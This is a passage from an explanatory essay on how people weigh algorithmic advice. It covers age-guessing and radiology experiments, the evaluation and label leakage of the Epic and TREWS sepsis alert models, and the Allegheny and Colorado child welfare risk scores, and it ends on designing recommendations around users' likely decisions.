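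The large jumps make more sense if participants did not fully believe their own extreme numbers. They had good reason to doubt them, since their first estimates were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. The small movements near the middle are harder to justify, because people who were unsure had the most to gain from the advice.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule fitted the average responses better than a distorted version of Bayes' rule. A person looks for the closest belief that agrees with the message, then moves part of the way toward it. If p is the person's estimate that the face is over 21, and p is below 0.5 when the AI's verdict is "over 21", then

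new estimate = p + w × (0.5 − p)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. If p is already above 0.5, the estimate stays the same. Someone who follows this rule becomes less certain but never crosses 50%. A researcher who measured confidence would conclude that the advice had a strong effect, and a manager who counted changed decisions would conclude that it had none.

Some participants did change their answers, and overall accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. Always following the AI would have raised it to 76%, so they achieved less than a third of that gain. The participants were members of the public guessing strangers' ages for a possible $6 bonus. A police officer or psychologist may have more to lose by admitting that a machine was right.

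### Experience, reputation and time

Experience seems to reduce the influence of both correct and wrong advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes research showing that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice. The mammography results fit the finding about novices. A hospital that gives a tool only to senior staff may therefore get fewer automation errors but also fewer useful corrections.

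A tool's reputation may depend more on what users have seen it do than on what they have read about it. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most people, but this half revised their estimates in much the same way as the other half. The radiologists, in contrast, had watched the supposed AI get ten images right. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that this explains the results, but stating a tool's accuracy in its user manual is probably not enough to make people accept surprising advice.

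Participants' reactions to the AI did not visibly change over the 160 rounds either. They received no feedback, so they had no direct way to discover that the AI was more accurate than they were. They seemed to adjust their answers less on the next face after advice that looked wrong to them, but this effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other factors. People who use a real tool for months will sometimes learn how a case turned out, and the experiment did not test how that would change their response to surprises.

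Time pressure probably makes people defer more to the tool. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, cites an experiment in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10. Selten and colleagues' officers filled in a survey. An officer chasing a getaway car has to decide at once and might rely more on the AI, or on habit.

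### Judging before seeing the advice

The experiments also differed in when participants saw the advice. Bashkirova and Krpan's participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, while the Dutch officers and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the advice before answering. People may defend an answer they have already given but use advice as a starting point when they have not yet answered. This could help explain why the psychologists appeared stubborn and the radiologists compliant.

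In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if people record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording the provisional answer did not make them slower.

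People who commit to a decision before seeing a recommendation can still change their minds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, all participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they switched about half the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Committing first also leaves a record of what users would have decided alone.

Whether asking users to answer first improves decisions depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with them. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the tool is right on 60 of them. If users follow the tool 60% of the time, regardless of whether it is right, they correct 36 mistakes and make 24 new ones, for a net gain of 12. If answering first lowers that rate to 40%, the net gain falls to 8. If the tool is right on only 40 of the questions, the same change reduces a net loss of 12 to a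 net loss of 8. Asking users to answer first is therefore a sensible precaution with an unproven tool, but it leads to fewer correct decisions once the tool is usually right when it disagrees with them.

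## Sepsis alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

The experimenters could decide whether people saw advice before or after forming a view, but in a hospital the order depends on how quickly a doctor notices that something is wrong. Software that warns of sepsis often alerts doctors after they have noticed. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics save lives, so an alert is most useful before anyone suspects the illness.

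### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, the same type of formula the Dutch police's forecasting system used. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it turned the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose a threshold, and any score that reached it triggered an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

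A patient's record contains vital signs and laboratory results, but also orders that reflect what doctors suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor prescribes them at 2:00, the score may rise at 2:20. If the patient then meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3:00, a researcher who later checks the records will count the rise as a correct prediction made 40 minutes in advance. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage.

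An extreme example shows how accurate such a model can look. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order an early blood culture for 30 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A program that sends an alert whenever a doctor orders a blood culture would catch 60% of the cases, and 24% of its alerts (30 of 125) would be correct. Doctors would learn nothing from these alerts, because they placed the orders themselves.

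### One useful alert in 38

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The blood culture program in the example would have an AUROC of 0.75.

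At the hospital's threshold, the model would have triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It would have caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients. The alerts did not prompt that treatment, because the researchers left out stays in which staff could have received them, as Kamran and colleagues note. That leaves at most 183 patients for whom an alert might have changed a decision for the better, or one for every 38 stays with alerts.

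The 183 patients are 7% of everyone with sepsis, so the model must have caught more than 7% of the cases that clinicians missed. The researchers' own wording of this result is misleading. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes them as writing that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", and Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* repeats the claim.

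Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. The team considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

### Accuracy before the first order

Kamran and colleagues studied a larger sample from the same hospital, with 77,582 stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then recalculated the model's accuracy using each patient's highest score up to each of three points in the stay.

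| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so a patient with an alert before the first order was no more likely to have it than the average patient.

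The type of order mattered too. When the researchers cut off the scores only at the first order for fluids, the AUROC barely changed, at 0.61. When they cut them off at the first blood culture instead, it fell to 0.53. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on their suspicions should show this pattern.

But copying doctors probably explains only part of the fall in Epic's AUROC. The researchers also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded its scores after the first order. Epic's fell by 0.15, so more than half of that fall may have come from having to predict earlier with less data.

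The scoring method may also have made both models look worse than they were. Scores could count for days if a patient didn't have sepsis, but only until the first order if the patient did. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, and half of the others stayed at least 86 hours. If every patient had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold each hour, the chance of an alert would be 5% over 5 hours and 58% over 86 hours. This could explain how a model did slightly worse than guessing. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the 0.87 was misleading than that the model could not predict sepsis before doctors recognized it.

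### Testing a tool on what its users do not know

Evaluations should test a tool on cases where its user does not yet know the answer. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, explained in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that data collected after a clinician suspects sepsis can make a model look strong without showing that it would help. Researchers studying recommender systems had found the same flaw in tests that reward a program for suggesting bananas.

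An evaluator needs to know when the user first formed a view. This is easier in hospitals, where software records the time of every order, than in police departments, which would have to ask officers where they planned to patrol.

Even with good timestamps, the definition of sepsis can depend on what doctors do. Many models learn from Sepsis-3, a widely used definition that requires both organ damage and a suspected infection. In hospital records, researchers usually count an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whom no doctor suspected is therefore recorded as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though it could have been especially valuable if the doctors had missed a real case.

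The official onset can also come too late to be a useful target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicts the onset four hours ahead would therefore alert them three hours after that time.

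A late alert can still be useful if the doctor suspects sepsis but has not started treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 randomized trial of Epic's model with 598 sepsis patients in a US emergency department. Staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the software recorded them without showing them for the other 313. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours without, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. Over the next four weeks, patients in the visible-alert group had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group.

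The trial also sent an automatic notice to a pharmacist, who may deserve much of the credit. Still, the trial suggests that alerts should not be judged only by whether they tell people something new. Police officers do not always patrol a hot spot they know about, and a busy doctor who suspects sepsis may not have ordered the antibiotics yet.

### Why staff stop checking alerts

Unexpected alerts that are usually wrong cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which staff see so many unhelpful alerts that they start to ignore all of them. The 2021 Michigan study shows how quickly this could happen. The alert rate was 18%, and 12% of alerts were right, Fierce Healthcare reports. The table converts the study's counts into results for 1,000 hospital stays.

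| Result | Stays per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Alert, but no sepsis | 159 |
| Alert for sepsis that clinicians treated on time | 17 |
| Alert for sepsis that clinicians did not treat on time | 5 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 44 |

Of the 181 alerts, staff could fairly call 159 wrong and 17 obvious. A doctor who receives 20 alerts has a 59% chance of never seeing one for a patient who was not getting timely antibiotics. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 88% of the time and might never hear about the exceptions.

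For the hospital as a whole, the alerts might still be worth checking. If each check takes five minutes, staff would spend a little over three hours for each late-treated patient they found, which seems reasonable for a disease this deadly. But an individual doctor wastes minutes on alerts every day and hardly ever sees the benefit. The estimate leaves out repeated alerts for the same patient, interruptions to other work, and the harm from unnecessary antibiotics if doctors follow false alarms as readily as the radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

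Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cases. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an alert should be right about 60% of the time to balance fatigue against better decisions. The Epic model was far below that at all of their cut-offs. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that in most of the systems it cites, staff responded to only 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigned people to respond to them.

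### How clinicians used TREWS

Staff paid much more attention to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Over two years in five hospitals, it sent alerts for about 7% of 469,419 patient stays. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of those evaluations.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. All of them preferred TREWS to the alert it replaced, a simple rule that fired repeatedly for the same patient, even when the diagnosis was already clear. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test.

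Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that could bring a patient to their attention or help them decide whom to see next. Doctors who disagreed with an alert said they relied on their own judgment. One said the system "can't help you with what it can't see", such as how a patient looks at the bedside. None of the clinicians fully understood how the model worked, and they did not think an explanation of its logic would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues recommended it, or they knew how its developers had tested it.

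The developers also made the alerts less surprising. After feedback from clinicians, they had TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage that staff could check, because a doctor who sees nothing wrong with a patient may reject the alert and trust the next one less. The delay probably helped adoption, but it shortened the warning time that is the main reason to have such a system.

Henry's team asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. They suggested evidence from trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. The second suggestion fits the two-option example, in which a surprising answer that turns out to be right raises trust.

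Unexpected alerts were still harder to accept. The hospitals' logs include 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians evaluated within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed 712 of those alerts (29%), more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms. A warning may have been most useful for those patients.

### Fewer deaths after prompt confirmation

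Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients at the same five hospitals for whom TREWS had sent an alert before they received antibiotics. That restriction excludes the most obvious late alerts, though a doctor may suspect sepsis well before giving the first dose. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in the hospital. Their death rate was nearly a fifth lower after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

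This does not show that TREWS prevented those deaths, because nobody assigned patients to prompt confirmation at random. Suppose 12% of patients with typical symptoms and 20% of patients with confusing symptoms die, whatever the response to the alert. If 80% of the promptly confirmed patients have typical symptoms but only 40% of the others do, the death rates will be 13.6% and 16.8%. The first rate is 19% lower, even though prompt confirmation prevented no deaths.

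Adjustment can correct for such differences only if they appear in the record. Confirmation may also have been quicker on well-staffed shifts, when patients get better care for other reasons. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study measures the value of a quick response more than the value of the software. Some of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that markets TREWS.

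The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. Suchi Saria, who led its development, argued in HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) that screening has to start before a clinician suspects sepsis, because that is where the extra time comes from. The article says the tool detects cases 2 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods and cut deaths by nearly 20%, but does not explain how either figure was measured. Comparing the time of each alert with the time of the doctor's first order would directly test Saria's argument.

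### A revised Epic model and new trials

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It uses a series of decision trees, much as HunchLab did for crime, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients the model caught, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

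This is a large improvement on the test that the first version failed. However, staff could see the new model's alerts during the study, which weakens the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can be counted as correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found that the overall sepsis rate had not changed after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. They also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria in the first hour, before staff had the blood count that the model needs.

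False alarms remain common. With the new version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. That works out to nearly 190 alerts per 1,000 visits at Michigan, but only about 50 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. In the 2021 study, the first version would have triggered about as many alerts at Michigan while catching only 33% of cases, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

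Better predictions do not guarantee faster treatment. In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, Scott and colleagues (2025) introduced alerts at four children's emergency departments in random order. The alerts were meant to identify children at high risk of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood flow, before they developed it. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, 39.0% of children received early treatment with the alerts and 38.9% without them. The alerts also had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. The trial measured results in children with "concern for sepsis", so staff may already have been worried about many of them.

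A trial at a Thai hospital found a modest benefit from alerts sent by a machine-learning model. With the alerts, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without the alerts. There was little delay to remove, because the median time to antibiotics was already 50 minutes without the alerts. It was 46 minutes with them.

The best evidence that alerts can save lives comes from a trial of a much simpler tool. For *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on an alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order. The alert automatically scored a short checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, which a nurse could also have scored at the bedside. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients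 died in the hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alert, and that patients with an alert were more likely to get a lactate test and fluids. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so the researchers had to separate the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

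## Child welfare scores that disagree with the screener

A child welfare worker who dismisses a report of neglect may never learn what happened to the child unless someone calls again, whereas a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert often learns within days whether the patient had sepsis. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the staff who handle neglect reports have used a risk score since August 2016. The score often surprises them, partly because it predicts something other than what they have to decide.

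### From a phone call to a number

When a teacher or relative calls the county's hotline, a call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the people involved and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Staff must investigate some reports, including those of sexual abuse or bodily injury, whatever the score.

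The tool draws on hundreds of facts in county records, such as earlier child welfare reports, criminal cases and behavioral health treatment. The first version combined two statistical models, one estimating the chance that a child would be removed from home and the other the chance of another call about the child (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The tool sorted each probability into one of 20 equal-sized ranks, then displayed the highest rank that any child in the report got from either model. A score of 20 could therefore mean that another call about an older brother was likely, even if the caller was worried about a baby.

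If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, though staff could override this with a supervisor's approval. Below that threshold, the tool gave staff only the score to interpret.

### Future removal and present danger

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as the estimated probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The screener has to decide whether today's report justifies an investigation. A teenager who skips school may get a high score because the family has a long history with the county, although the report describes no danger. A first report about a small child may get a low score because the county has little on file, even if the caller describes something alarming.

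For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. Most said they looked for immediate threats to a child's safety. Some thought a two-year forecast usefully complemented that focus but were unsure how to combine the two. Others thought long-term risk should play no part in the decision.

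Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it depends on what the agency and the courts do. One screener pointed out that an investigation makes removal more likely, since "we're the only ones that can remove the children". The same screener had thought the tool would find families the county had missed, but saw it flag families the county kept investigating. A screener may therefore find a high score unsurprising given a family's past, but still think it doesn't justify an investigation today.

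### Seventeen months with some faulty scores

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Database queries sometimes returned a zero where the records held another value, so the tool could miss part of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it. De-Arteaga's team recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions up to December 2017, leaving out calls where staff had no choice.

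The tool did change decisions. Screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but they shifted their investigations toward calls with high scores. Among calls that would have received the mandatory label if the data had been correct, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

But they did not follow every label. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

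An override is useful if it corrects an error. Screeners who were merely resisting the algorithm would override correct and mistaken labels at the same rate. If 20 of every 100 labels were mistaken, screeners who overrode 34% of labels regardless of accuracy would have caught about seven of the mistakes. At the observed rates, they would have caught about nine, while also overriding about 25 of the 80 correct labels. Screeners could therefore tell mistaken labels from correct ones, but not very well. Some of those 25 overrides may also have been sound, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular report.

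The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigating, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Caseworkers do not see the score, according to Kawakami and colleagues, so it is unlikely to have influenced them directly. Screeners were right to reject surprisingly low scores that clashed with the rest of the evidence, because trusting them would have left many families whose scores were too low without help.

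Screeners could do this without noticing the fault. They could read the original records and had been trained to decide without a score, so a screener who ignored the score would have corrected many of the same errors. Screeners would have had less protection against mistakes in the records themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the rise from 58% to 71% came from the displayed number. Among the cases that deserved the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the number had caused the whole rise, the rate should have been lower when the score was that far off, although errors that large were uncommon. The launch may also have made screeners read the records more carefully.

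### When screeners discount a score

The screeners Kawakami's team observed often had good reasons to discount a high score. In one case, the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, the score seemed high because separated parents kept reporting each other. These screeners had information that the model lacked, as did the German and Swiss police staff who rejected a burglary alert because a former partner had taken the television.

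Other reasons depended on guesses about how the tool worked. The county told staff little about the model because it worried that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners experimented anyway, for example by running the tool with and without a relative. Many concluded that larger families got higher scores. More parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. A screener who discounted a 17 because the family had many children would have been correcting for an effect that did not exist.

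Screeners also used to bet informally on the score before running the tool. They were often right, which suggests that they could predict much of the tool's output.

Managers discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and some staff said they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgment to avoid criticism. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched that screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, although the score was below the mandatory threshold. The county's override rate therefore probably understates how often staff disagreed with the tool.

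Staff found scores in the middle of the range the hardest to use. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports the same pattern in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed the decision. The transcripts showed no principled opposition to algorithms.

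Ignoring a middling score, such as a 10, makes sense if the worker also thinks the risk is about average. But a worker who thinks a child is in extreme danger, or in none, should take some notice of it.

Extreme scores attract attention only if they are rare. In Illinois, a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback estimated that more than 4,100 children had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, according to Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), part of a newsletter series critical of these tools. The tool put the chance at 100% for 369 children under nine. The state ended the program in 2017. Allegheny's ranks avoid such absurd predictions, because a 20 means only that a child's risk is high relative to other children's.

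### A randomized trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Some of the same developers built it, but Grimon and Mills evaluated it separately. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, mostly using the family's history with child welfare agencies. It did not use the new allegation, which the team read aloud before looking at the score.

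Between November 2020 and March 2022, the software randomly showed the score for some families and withheld it for others. The final sample had 4,681 children. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in 73% of the cases where it was available. To measure harm, the researchers counted visits starting 30 days after the report in hospital records, which the tool's developers had not seen.

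| Hospital visits per child | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

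The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six results has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. For injuries, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index that combines all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The six measures overlap, since one visit can count as both urgent and an injury, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate measures would be. The trial provides fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

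The results on race are weaker because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were about 19 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child with the same level of predicted risk. Access to the score reduced the overall racial gap by an estimated 13 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. It was much larger, and significant, among children with risk scores in the lower half. But some of the groups in that comparison had only a couple of dozen children, and the preregistered version of the analysis found no significant change.

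Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by more than half, but none of those changes was significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers withdrew after finding a calculation error.

### Better decisions that did not follow the score

The Colorado teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the rate was nearly the same at every level of the score. A manager who measured adherence would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

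The teams did seem to choose different families to investigate when they saw the score. Caseworkers found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6% without the score. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, although this result was borderline significant. The drop was especially large among those with a score of 20. Their later harm was far above average when teams didn't see the score but close to average when they did, which suggests that the teams had become better at deciding which high scores to override.

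Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Notes from the meetings offer some support. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". The score helped mostly in complicated cases, such as those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes.

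The researchers also suggest that workers considered how much good another investigation would do. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, which a visit would lower to 38%, and another has a 10% chance, which a visit would lower to 4%. A risk score would rank the first child higher, but visiting the second prevents three times as much harm. Another visit could also do little for many high-scoring families, because within the past year the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

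This account is plausible but hard to confirm. The changes in wording were small, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the benefit may have come from a reminder to consider the family's history rather than from the score itself. A trial could test this by giving some teams a short written history instead of a score.

The trial also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow it. The researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favored the algorithm, its results were slightly worse than those of the teams with the tool, but the difference was within the margin of error. The evidence that the tool helped the teams is therefore stronger than the evidence that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

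### Unequal errors and scores that families cannot see

Critics argue that these tools treat some families unfairly. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis found that the Allegheny tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher risk scores to households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in the AI Incident Database.

A tool can make unequal errors even if a high score means the same chance of removal in every group. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 children in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, and courts later remove half of the flagged children in each group from their homes. Including children the tool didn't flag, courts remove 150 in the first group and 75 in the second. The tool has then wrongly flagged 100 of the 850 children who stay home in the first group, or 12%, and 50 of the 925 in the second, or 5%. This comparison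 assumes that the removals were correct. If the agency watches one group more closely, some removals in that group may reflect the scrutiny instead of greater harm.

Staff may correct some of the tool's unfairness. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that Allegheny workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool alone would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff applied the mandatory label more readily to Black children than to white children. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimated that following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. But staff must feel free to override the tool, and Allegheny's monthly discussions of override rates discouraged some of them from doing so.

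Families have little chance to contest a score they do not know about. Caseworkers in Allegheny do not see the score, so they cannot tell parents what it was. If the tool counts an absent father by mistake, the family has to rely on the screener to notice.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services responds in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the score supports professional judgment and does not replace it. It also cites an independent ethics review that approved of the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports a similar argument from New York City's child welfare agency, which sees no need for public oversight of its algorithms because they only prioritize cases for staff to review.

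These replies are reasonable for the final decision, but an investigation can be frightening even if it finds nothing. Greater average accuracy also does not help a family whose record contains a mistake. Agencies could let parents check the records behind a score after an investigation begins. The county's worry about manipulation applies less here, because parents cannot rewrite official records as easily as a screener can change an entry.

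### Child welfare tools in 2026

Allegheny County's website still describes the tool as part of its screening process. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination, begun in 2022, had produced no public findings by July 2026. Project Milk Carton reports that Oregon has dropped its screening tool, but Los Angeles County decided in late 2024 to make a risk model permanent after a pilot in three offices. The Colorado county gave its teams the score for every family after the trial ended. Other agencies have since adopted similar tools.

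The US government is now paying for more predictive tools in child welfare. PMC Intelligence Desk describes a $6 million program that offers state, territorial and tribal agencies up to $600,000 each for these tools, including ones for hotline calls. Indiana has begun a three-year federal pilot worth $600,000, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Its algorithm will match children already in foster care with families, so it will not affect which reports the state investigates.

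## Choosing advice by what the user would do without it

In several of the earlier cases, people adjusted a tool's output after seeing how users reacted to it. The TREWS developers delayed sepsis alerts until staff could check a sign of organ damage, and Dutch police analysts deleted forecasts that made no sense to them. Some researchers want to design tools around the user's reaction from the start, instead of having them simply report the most accurate prediction. The designer asks what the user would decide without the tool, how each recommendation would change that decision, and whether the change would be an improvement.

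### The decision a person would have made anyway

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) develop this approach for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant. For each applicant, they consider what the same manager would do after a "hire" recommendation, after a "don't hire" recommendation, and after no recommendation. Only one of these decisions happens, so the designer has to estimate the others. If a recommendation never pushes a manager toward the opposite decision, there are four kinds of case.

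| Manager's decision with no recommendation | Would the manager follow advice? | Effect of "hire" | Effect of "don't hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | Yes | None | Manager rejects instead |
| Reject | Yes | Manager hires instead | None |
| Hire | No | None | None |
| Reject | No | None | None |

To decide whether to recommend hiring a certain type of applicant, the designer therefore needs to know the quality of those whom the manager would reject without advice but hire if advised to. A standard prediction gives the average quality of all applicants of that type, which can lead to the opposite recommendation.

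McLaughlin and Spiess showed this in an online experiment with 1,083 participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

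Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so the most accurate recommendation for that type was "hire". But two of the good applicants were engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway, and only one of the other three applicants was good. A participant who hired the engineers regardless and otherwise followed the advice would get three of the five decisions right if told "hire" and four if told "don't hire".

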